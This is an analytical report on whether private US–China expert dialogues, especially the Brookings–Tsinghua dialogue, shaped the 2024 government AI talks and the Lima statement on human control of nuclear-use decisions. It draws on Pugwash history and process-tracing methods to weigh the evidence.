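# The influence of unofficial dialogue on the 2024 US–China AI talks and the nuclear human-control statement

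## What is unofficial dialogue, and how could one show that it influenced a government?

On 15 November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and endorsed government talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). Officials from the two countries held the first such talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made that statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

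American and Chinese experts had been discussing the same questions in private since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. Some participants say their work helped bring about what the presidents later did, which is a causal claim about decisions that a few people made in private. Scholars of diplomacy have debated such claims for decades, mostly about the Cold War, and their vocabulary and methods apply fairly directly to the Lima case.

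### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments and are conducted by serving officials. Track II talks are among experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both experts and serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The Geneva talks were Track I, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is Track II.

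CIPS's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* explains that the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s, though the practice is older. According to a Princeton University report that adopts his definition, Montville meant unofficial talks to let people explore solutions without bargaining for advantage, and to prepare public opinion so that leaders run less political risk when they compromise.

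How close such a group should be to government is an old worry, which practitioners call the "Autonomy Dilemma". According to Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, a group with few government connections can think more independently, but its results tend to have little effect because officials neither know nor trust its members. Officials listen to a group with close connections, but its meetings may become an exchange of official positions. The distinction between official and unofficial participation also blurs in practice. Jerome Wiesner, an engineering professor who became science adviser to the US president, took part in unofficial nuclear talks during the Cold War. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the historian John Krige argues that it made no difference whether Wiesner attended "personally" or officially, since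 he would have put forward the views current in Washington either way.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. AI could be used at several points in this process. It could search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch (warning). It could rank the options that advisers put before a leader, or predict the enemy's next move (advice). It could itself order the use of a weapon (decision). It could also route or authenticate orders to missile crews and submarines (transmission).

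The Lima statement's principle of human control concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader still satisfies it even if software produced the warning and ranked the options, and the leader has only a few minutes to choose. This matters for any claim of influence, because an expert group's work on early warning does not amount to proposing what the presidents affirmed.

### How ideas reach a government, and how they travel back

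Scholars use the word "transfer" for the movement of an idea, wording or contact from an unofficial dialogue into government policy. Most simply, a participant comes home and briefs an official on what the other side's experts said. People can also carry ideas into government when they change jobs. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) records that Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger took part in a seminar on arms control at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960. All three later advised presidents.

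Wording can also pass from unofficial talks to governments. Experts propose sentences to each other and learn which ones the other side cannot accept, so an official who later uses the remaining wording is less likely to be surprised by objections. Finally, a dialogue may give a government more confidence that the other side is willing to talk at all. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) similarly argues that in many cases such talks influence governments as much by showing that a new approach is possible as by offering any particular proposal. Its example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iranians and Westerners had discussed the issue unofficially for years, but official negotiators produced the specific terms.

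How often unofficial dialogue influences governments is disputed. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem to see what each contributed to negotiations and by which strategy. Such comparisons are useful but rare. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) argues that the existing literature overstates the impact of these dialogues, while policy practitioners see few concrete results from them. Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, devotes an appendix to the difficulty of tracking transfer from unofficial to official talks. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, separate direct influence on a state's policy from indirect influence on the climate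 of opinion in which officials make policy. Claims of indirect influence are much easier to make and much harder to refute.

Ideas can also pass from governments into unofficial dialogue. A government may have its experts float a position it already holds, so that it can see the reaction and disown the idea if the reaction is bad. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards, provide well-documented cases. Using Chinese archives, the historian Gordon Barrett shows in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* that senior Communist Party officials helped select the Chinese participants, shape their message and set their objectives. One possible objective in 1960 was to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

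Soviet practice was similar. According to Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), the Party's Central Committee approved the delegation to the first conference, made up of three scientists and a translator who also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Within about a month, on the Party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests and praising the Pugwash initiative.

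Western governments applied pressure too. In 1964 Bundy, by then national security adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, declined to have the president send the customary greeting to a Pugwash conference. American participants took this as a warning. One of them, Bernard Feld of MIT, wrote that at the next meeting he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would.

Ideas can also pass from a government to the experts, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove influence because it leaves nearly the same traces as transfer from the experts to a government. In both cases, experts agree on a sentence and two governments adopt it some months later. If one of the governments supplied the sentence, the experts may still have been useful as messengers, but they did not change that government's mind.

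### What the archives showed about Pugwash

The best-known claim of Pugwash's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had independently developed the argument that a country facing such defences would build more warheads to overwhelm them. They also argued that in a crisis missile defences would favour whichever country struck first, because its defences would have to stop only a weakened reply. The physicist von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that the Americans proposed a treaty in conversations with Soviet scientists in 1964.

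This counts as influence on the Soviet government only if Soviet scientists also came to accept the argument and passed it to their leaders, and the leaders acted on it. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* is the most careful test of these steps. It relies largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's interviews and research in Russian archives.

The first link is well supported. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change credited it to informal meetings in between. The conferences conveyed an American idea to the Soviet side, and Rani found no sign that the idea originated there.

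The second link is weaker. Soviet scientists had personal and institutional connections that gave them access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to others who decided arms control policy. But there is, in Rani's words, "only very limited evidence" that the scientists appealed to those leaders. Soviet secrecy would explain the shortage of evidence just as well as inaction by the scientists would.

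Evangelista found one document that looks like proof. In a memorandum of 24 September 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote that several proposals discussed at Pugwash had later come up "at the government level" and fed into treaties. Evangelista lists six agreements that Millionshchikov linked to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But, as Evangelista notes in the forum with Clavarino and colleagues, Millionshchikov was seeking to justify continued government support for his group. That gave him a reason to overstate its results. According to an interviewer's notes from 1994, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope.

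The archives provide little conclusive evidence about the last link, the leaders' reasons. Soviet leaders also heard the scientists' argument from American officials, and they wanted an arms control success for its own sake. Their technical advisers may also have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case the leaders lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as the one Evangelista favours, in which the scientists' argument was decisive.

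A US–China dialogue may not work as Pugwash did at its best. Evangelista points out that unofficial Soviet–American contacts were rare, whereas Americans and Chinese meet constantly, so contacts between arms control scientists are "not so 'special'". Scientists had privileged access to the Soviet leadership because they were respected. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have anything comparable.

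### Which evidence would count

Process tracing is a method of testing a causal claim about one case by asking what evidence each rival explanation predicts. Evidence that every explanation predicts is of little use. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, distinguishes tests by what follows from passing or failing them. Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out, but passing one proves little. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing one does not rule it out. Other evidence is a "straw in the wind", which makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely.

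For unofficial dialogue, five sorts of evidence deserve attention.

- **Timing** is a hoop test. If officials had settled on a policy before any expert raised it, the experts did not cause them to adopt it. If the experts came first, the claim survives, and nothing more.
- **Access** means that somebody in the dialogue could reach somebody who drafted or decided. A dated briefing is worth more than a reputation for being well connected.
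- **Distinctive content** is a match that coincidence would not easily produce. Many people would write unprompted that humans should control nuclear weapons. An odd term, or a compromise phrase that neither government had used before, would be better evidence.
- **Testimony** depends on who gives it. Participants and their funders gain from a story of success, so they might well tell one whether or not the dialogue mattered. An official who drafted the policy and has no stake in the dialogue gives up some credit by sharing it with outsiders.
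- **The counterfactual** is what would have happened without the dialogue. There might have been no statement, or a later one, or the same one in other words, and these are different claims. When a reader asked Rani whether the Pugwash discussions had been necessary for the ABM Treaty or merely helpful, the answer was that the treaty could have come about without them, but probably would not have.

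A numerical example makes the differences between these kinds of evidence easier to see. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, sets out process tracing as a form of Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence changes a belief according to how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Let *p* be the initial belief that the experts influenced the government, *a* the probability of finding a piece of evidence if they did, and *b* the probability of finding it if they did not. Then:

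new belief = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that experts influenced an official text. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates about the Lima statement. The text turns out to match the experts' wording. A match is 95% likely if the experts had influence, but the wording is fairly obvious, so a match is 80% likely even if they didn't. Confidence rises only to about 34%, which is 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.56). Suppose instead that a disinterested official says the experts made the difference. Officials seldom say such things, so this is only 30% likely even if the experts had influence, but it is 3% likely if they didn't. Confidence then rises from 30% to about 81%, which is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.021).

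| Evidence (illustrative) | Likelihood with influence | Likelihood without influence | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if a search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching wording | 95% | 80% | about 34% | about 10% |
| Disinterested official's testimony | 30% | 3% | about 81% | about 24% |

In the last column, matching wording (the hoop test) makes the claim only slightly more likely, but a clear mismatch would nearly rule it out. Testimony (the smoking gun) makes the claim much more likely, while its absence lowers the probability modestly, to 24%. Even that drop assumes that somebody asked the right officials and that they were free to answer. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for evaluators, distinguishes unavailable evidence from evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Unavailable evidence limits how confident one can become, but does not count against the claim in the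 same way. It is likely to be the norm with a government as closed as China's.

The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as well as the evidence. Someone who began at 10% would reach only about 53% on the same official's testimony. Separate items of evidence are also not always independent. If three participants in one dialogue all say that it worked, but all of them are repeating what the organiser told them, their statements amount to one piece of evidence.

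Methodologists disagree about whether such arithmetic belongs in the study of single cases. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends it. A critic's reply, *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, argues that the literature shows a persistent gap between principle and practice. It works through the simplest case, a murder, to list the complications an ordinary researcher would meet. The objection has some force here, because nobody can measure how often an official would credit outsiders who had changed nothing. If that figure is 10% instead of 3%, the testimony raises the belief from 30% to 56%, not 81%.

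## Which expert channels existed before the official talks, and what had they agreed?

Before the Lima statement, Americans and Chinese held at least four series of private meetings on military AI or the most advanced AI systems. Only participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue reported an agreement about nuclear decisions. In April 2024, two of the dialogue's American leaders wrote that both teams believed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle seven months later.

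The publication date is clear, but it is harder to establish when the teams reached this understanding and how firmly the Chinese side held it, because Tsinghua's own accounts from the same month omit it.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ran a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, the university's annual conference in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, said in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The teams first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on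 Security* (2022).

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, gave two reasons for it in the webinar. First, he feared that the two governments would misread each other's intentions. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which persuaded many people that AI was advancing very fast. There was talk of an arms race in both capitals, but the governments were hardly communicating about AI. Second, he believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had emerged between two powers and then spread to others, and that an understanding between the two leading AI powers might spread in the same way.

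According to Meserole, the founders wanted from the start to produce norms that governments would take up. But Meserole was speaking two months after Lima, and events since the founding may have affected how he remembered the original aims.

### Who paid and who attended

Two private organisations funded the dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity founded by the businessman Andrew Forrest. After the opening round, the teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They held eleven rounds before Lima, and more than 30 people attended most of the later ones.

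John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was president of Brookings, led the American side at first. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, led it by the time of the official talks. Ryan Hass, the American project lead, had handled a state visit by Xi while in government. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic moderated a session in Milan in September 2023, about seven weeks before the Woodside summit, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

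Fu Ying led the Chinese side. Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, was its project lead for several years. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Zhu is not on the list, which ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

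The label "Track II" fits this group loosely. Besides Zhu, a researcher from the US National Defense University, which the Pentagon runs, moderated a session in June 2024. Neither was a policymaker, but both worked for military institutions. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, also disclosed that the two think tanks invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and reported on the project's progress. (This Zhu is Zhu Rongsheng, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre.)

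The experts' routine contact with their governments is good evidence of access, but it is also what one would expect if either government was using the dialogue to float its own positions. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said that governments have "total deniability" about what such groups produce and can pick up some of it or walk away. He added that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues", so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas for them.

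### Memos and scenarios

The teams agreed at the beginning not to publicise their work. Before the first rounds, each side circulated memos setting out its understanding of various topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about "failure modes", the ways AI systems go wrong.

He reasoned that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not know how unreliable military AI can be, they will expect China to deploy it early and be tempted to skip safety work themselves to keep up. Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side's experts know about the failures weakens this argument for haste but does not remove it, because a country's generals may ignore a risk that its experts understand.

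The teams made their first results public in December 2020. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, described three rounds of talks on four subjects:

- targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack
- proportionality and human oversight
- limits on the data used to train weapons
- the role of the two countries in setting international norms

The teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the talks should continue. They announced nothing specific about nuclear weapons. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, wrote of mounting concern about AI in nuclear command and control. He was introducing the two essays and presented this as his own observation, not as something the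 teams had agreed.

The nuclear question came up in the scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution designed many of them. She began with simple hypothetical cases to draw people away from prepared positions. They covered the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, and the connection between AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country was which, because neither would want the accident to happen. Once the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The American and Chinese teams also took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

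Schneider told the webinar that the scenarios "eventually" reached nuclear use, but then recalled that even the first attempt had included it, so her account leaves the timing unclear. The teams were using scenarios by 30 October 2021, when they worked through five cases of escalation involving AI and autonomy. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*, both sides concluded that AI-enabled weapons call for extra caution and restraint "in high-risk areas". The Tsinghua account gives no example of such an area, though nuclear forces would be an obvious one.

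It is therefore reasonably clear that the experts discussed AI and nuclear use, probably years before Lima. However, players in a scenario exercise can discuss how a machine's mistake might lead to nuclear war without agreeing on what their governments should promise.

### The April 2024 understanding

The ninth round took place in Munich on 18 February 2024. Both institutions reported that the teams discussed the first six terms for a planned glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Neither mentioned a session on nuclear weapons.

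On 5 April 2024, with the first official talks expected within weeks, Hass and Kahl summarised the dialogue's results in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They repeated the 2020 points about international law and human oversight. The teams now also shared the view that a person, never an AI system, must control the "final decision" on using nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

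The word "final" allows AI to be used for warning and advice, as the Lima statement does. The word "responsible" adds the implication that a leader could not blame the machine afterwards.

Hass and Kahl listed the nuclear understanding among the dialogue's achievements but did not ask the two governments to adopt it. They recommended that officials discuss human oversight of military AI in general, threats to critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. A reader in either government could easily have seen the understanding's relevance. But its absence from the experts' published proposals counts against the claim that they proposed the Lima statement, though they may have gone further in private.

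Tsinghua published its interim report the next day. It covers the same nine rounds under four headings: the risks of AI, terminology, military scenarios and governance. It does not mention nuclear weapons. Xiao and Zhu gave a fuller account on 28 April but did not mention a nuclear understanding. They came closest when they wrote that experts from both sides had stressed the importance of humans in crisis management.

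The Chinese team may have agreed but thought the subject too sensitive to publish on before its government had taken a position. Xiao and Zhu wrote in the same article that the official talks were more likely to cover general AI governance than military AI, which they called sensitive. Or Hass and Kahl may have described it as a common understanding when the Chinese participants saw it as a view that most people in the room happened to share.

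The first explanation seems more likely. In the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Three members of the Chinese team were on the panel, and none objected. One, Lu Chuanying, recalled that almost everyone in the scenario discussions had emphasised keeping AI under human control. But Xi had endorsed the principle himself by then, so agreeing with Kahl carried no political risk. A Chinese document from before Lima would be much stronger evidence.

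The date of the understanding is also uncertain. It was not among the points of agreement in December 2020, so the teams probably reached it between then and April 2024, but they may have reached it earlier and kept it private.

### The glossary and the last rounds before Lima

Early in the dialogue, the two teams found they were using the same words to mean different things. Xiao said they were encouraged by the example of the five nuclear powers recognised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. By February 2023 the Tsinghua team had proposed 64 AI terms and the Brookings team 42, and Tsinghua reported "joint interpretation" of 25.

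The teams published their work on 30 August 2024 as two glossaries, one from each side. The Americans explained in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that the aim was for each side to understand precisely what the other meant. They drew on government publications where they could, but presented no definition as official. So the Chinese reports of "consensus" on 25 terms do not mean that the teams agreed on 25 definitions. This is a reason for some caution about what a "common understanding" on nuclear use meant.

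The entries on "meaningful human control" show how far apart the sides could be. The American team gave three requirements:

- Operators must make informed and conscious decisions.
- They must have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers must have built and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that human control is effective.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team noted that the phrase was not an official military term and came from scholars' papers. They took it to mean that humans confirm what the system is doing at critical points, such as during target verification and before a strike.

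Neither team applied its definition to nuclear weapons, but the difference between them could matter there. If a president had four minutes to approve a launch that software had recommended, the president's confirmation might be enough under the Chinese definition, while under the American one it would also matter whether the president had enough information to judge the recommendation.

The American glossary has no entry on nuclear decisions. The nearest term is "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force first. It appears to be one of nine terms that the Americans added in March 2025, after the Lima meeting.

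The dialogue's other work in 2024 also contains little about nuclear weapons. In Bali on 16 and 17 June, the teams discussed the new official talks and simulated crises involving AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The eleventh round, in Venice on 7 October, was the last before Lima. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes sessions on disinformation and on the risks of advanced AI, including catastrophic risks in armed conflict. The published accounts contain no sign that the experts made a late push for a nuclear statement.

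### The Thailand meeting

Around the time of the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. Brandi Vincent interviewed two American participants for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior US official who spoke anonymously. The article did not identify who organised or funded the meeting.

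According to the anonymous official, the series began discussing AI in about 2018. The Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans used role-play to show that principles would not be enough. In one exercise, an AI-guided weapon mistakenly hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The participants saw that when relations were tense, nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the weapon. The group therefore turned to standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The official recalled one uncomfortable exchange in which a Chinese participant, possibly joking, suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough and said an accident would mean "one dead American".

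The group had close contact with the US government. Its American members met Pentagon officials from policy and technology offices before going to Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards. A briefing with a known date is better evidence of access than anything the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published about its contacts.

Shanahan mentioned AI in nuclear command and control as one reason why unofficial talks should inform official ones. This suggests that the subject came up in the Thailand group, but the group's known work was on testing. The group probably produced the white paper summarised in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper covers how to investigate accidents, an unusual interest that the Thailand group shared. American,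 Chinese, Indian and European experts completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion. One of its 22 recommended practices calls for tests to identify catastrophic errors, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems", a category that would normally include nuclear forces. The published summary does not address who should decide to use nuclear weapons.

### Companies and scientists

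In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and Canada's Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Shaikh Group, a conflict mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend.

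One participant told the Financial Times that the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, including officials at the White House. The governments therefore knew about the channel before Woodside. The participants said they talked about the risks of advanced AI and investment in safety research. Nobody has reported that they discussed nuclear weapons.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the Safe AI Forum, brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The Lima statement concerns a different problem, the decision to use weapons that states already have.

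*Topics for Track IIs*, a May 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warned that participants in talks about the technology itself might unintentionally reveal what their countries' AI systems can do, information that governments may want to keep secret. Talks about principles mostly avoid this risk. A statement that humans should control nuclear weapons doesn't reveal what any country's AI can do, which may help to explain why security experts could agree on one.

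### Experts on nuclear command and control

Some specialists worked more directly on nuclear systems. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyberattacks and nuclear command and control. A government whose nuclear systems come under cyberattack in a crisis may not know who is responsible or what they intend, and may escalate by mistake. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN 2026), which works on nuclear risks, notes that this Track II dialogue called for attention to the problem but that its points "were not reflected" in US–China policy outcomes.

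American and Chinese experts agreed on a danger to nuclear command and control, a closely related subject, and published their view, but their governments did not act on it. Anyone who looks only at the dialogue whose principle the presidents later endorsed will therefore overestimate how often such agreements lead to policy.

The US State Department's arms control bureau funded a project that commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking about AI in nuclear decision-making. The project produced the European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command* (2023). It was research, not a US–China dialogue, but it shows that part of the US government was already interested in the question in November 2023, five months before Hass and Kahl published their statement.

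The table lists the channels by starting date. It leaves out Henry Kissinger's diplomacy in 2023, which he conducted separately.

| Channel and dates | Participants' links to government | Position on nuclear decisions before Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Series that met in Thailand, May 2024 (AI on its agenda from about 2018) | Retired American officials who met Pentagon staff before the meeting and planned to do so after it | No known position; Shanahan mentioned AI in nuclear command and control as a concern |
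| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, October 2019 to October 2024 (eleven rounds before Lima) | Former senior officials on both sides, researchers from military universities, official observers, reports to government departments | Discussed in scenarios, probably by 2021; on 5 April 2024 the American side reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision; Tsinghua's April 2024 accounts do not mention it |
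| Carnegie–Shanghai Institutes work, report in 2021 | Experts from two policy institutes | Warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command and control; no known position on AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| AI companies and Chinese experts, Geneva, July and October 2023 | Organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials | No reported discussion |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Mainly academic scientists | No position on the decision to use nuclear weapons; in March 2024 proposed that AI should not help people design weapons of mass destruction |

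## How did AI talks get onto the agenda of the November 2023 summit?

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, prepared the agreement on AI talks that the two presidents endorsed at Woodside. They had discussed AI by mid-September 2023, four weeks before Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison publicly urged the presidents to do the same. No official is known to have credited Kissinger, or the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, with starting the talks. The experts may have made Beijing more willing to hold them, but there is little evidence that they did.

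### American interest and Chinese reluctance

US officials wanted to discuss military AI with China well before 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) that, from what he had heard, they had approached China about such talks several times and had "gotten burned". American diplomats came away thinking the Chinese were not engaging seriously.

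American policy gave Beijing some reason for suspicion. When Biden restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council had arms control partly in mind, according to The Japan Times (2023). They reasoned that the Chinese military might develop AI weapons more slowly without the chips, leaving time to work out rules for military AI. But the chip controls also became a grievance that Chinese officials wanted to raise in any talks about AI.

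In February 2023 the State Department proposed nonbinding norms, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Forty-five other countries had endorsed it by November, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, but China had not. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, explained that Chinese officials often resist the word "responsible" because they consider it politically charged and too vague.

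The first version of the declaration included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States had already made with France and Britain. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said two days before the Woodside summit that Washington had removed the passage after consulting other governments. Many had welcomed the commitment, but she did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for countries that might otherwise sign.

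The American side therefore did not need experts to persuade it to talk about AI. If unofficial dialogue made a difference in 2023, it probably did so by changing minds in Beijing, where evidence is hardest to get.

### From Vienna to Kissinger's visit

Sullivan and Wang first met in these roles in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. Relations were poor, partly because the United States had shot down a Chinese spy balloon in February. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023), the official listed Ukraine, Taiwan, detained Americans and drug trafficking among the subjects of more than eight hours of talks, but did not mention AI. The list was incomplete, so AI may have come up briefly. The official also pointed out that the Chinese statement on the meeting, unlike earlier ones, recognised a need to stabilise the relationship.

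Kissinger, who had been secretary of state in the 1970s, travelled to Beijing two months later, aged 100. He had been worried about AI for some time. The columnist David Ignatius reported that in November 2022 Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control, and described him as "obsessed" with the subject in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

Kissinger met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, on 18 July, Wang on 19 July and Xi on 20 July. He and Wang discussed AI, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023). There is no such record for the meeting with Xi. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers Taiwan and the history of US–China relations but not AI.

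Kissinger had unusually good access for a private citizen. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and climate envoy John Kerry had both just visited China without seeing Xi, according to The Edge Singapore. White House spokesman John Kirby said the administration had known about Kissinger's trip in advance. He called it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could meet the Chinese defence minister when the US government could not.

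The order of events fits the idea that Kissinger helped put AI on the agenda. The American account of the Vienna meeting does not mention AI, Kissinger then discussed it with Wang, and eight weeks later Wang discussed it with Sullivan. However, AI would probably have come up that September anyway. ChatGPT had made it a general political concern, seven American AI companies had given the White House safety pledges in July, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety. Biden said after Woodside that nearly every leader he met wanted to talk about AI. An account of what Kissinger and Wang told each other would be much stronger evidence than the order of events, but neither side has published one.

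### Malta and the call for a summit discussion

Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta on 16 and 17 September 2023, for about 12 hours. AP's *Biden’s national security adviser holds two days of talks in Malta* lists AI among the subjects. The United States told China it was ready to work together on AI, drugs and climate change, according to The Jakarta Post's *Biden top aide held hours of constructive talks with Chinese diplomat* (2023). These reports are the earliest clear public record of AI being discussed in the official channel that led to the summit.

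Kissinger and Allison (2023) published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs on 13 October. They argued that only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated AI models, which gave the two countries a short period to agree on guidelines. They proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco that November. Each president would explain how he assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was stopping its companies from exporting risks.

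The essay came too late to have put AI on Sullivan and Wang's agenda. It could have encouraged the presidents to take up the subject themselves, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The APEC summit was an obvious occasion to do so, and Biden had already said in September that he hoped to meet Xi soon.

The presidents also differed from the essay's recommendation by going straight to government talks. Kissinger and Allison wanted the leaders' first conversation to lead to an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, modelled on Track II diplomacy. They mentioned formal negotiations between governments only as part of a wider international effort.

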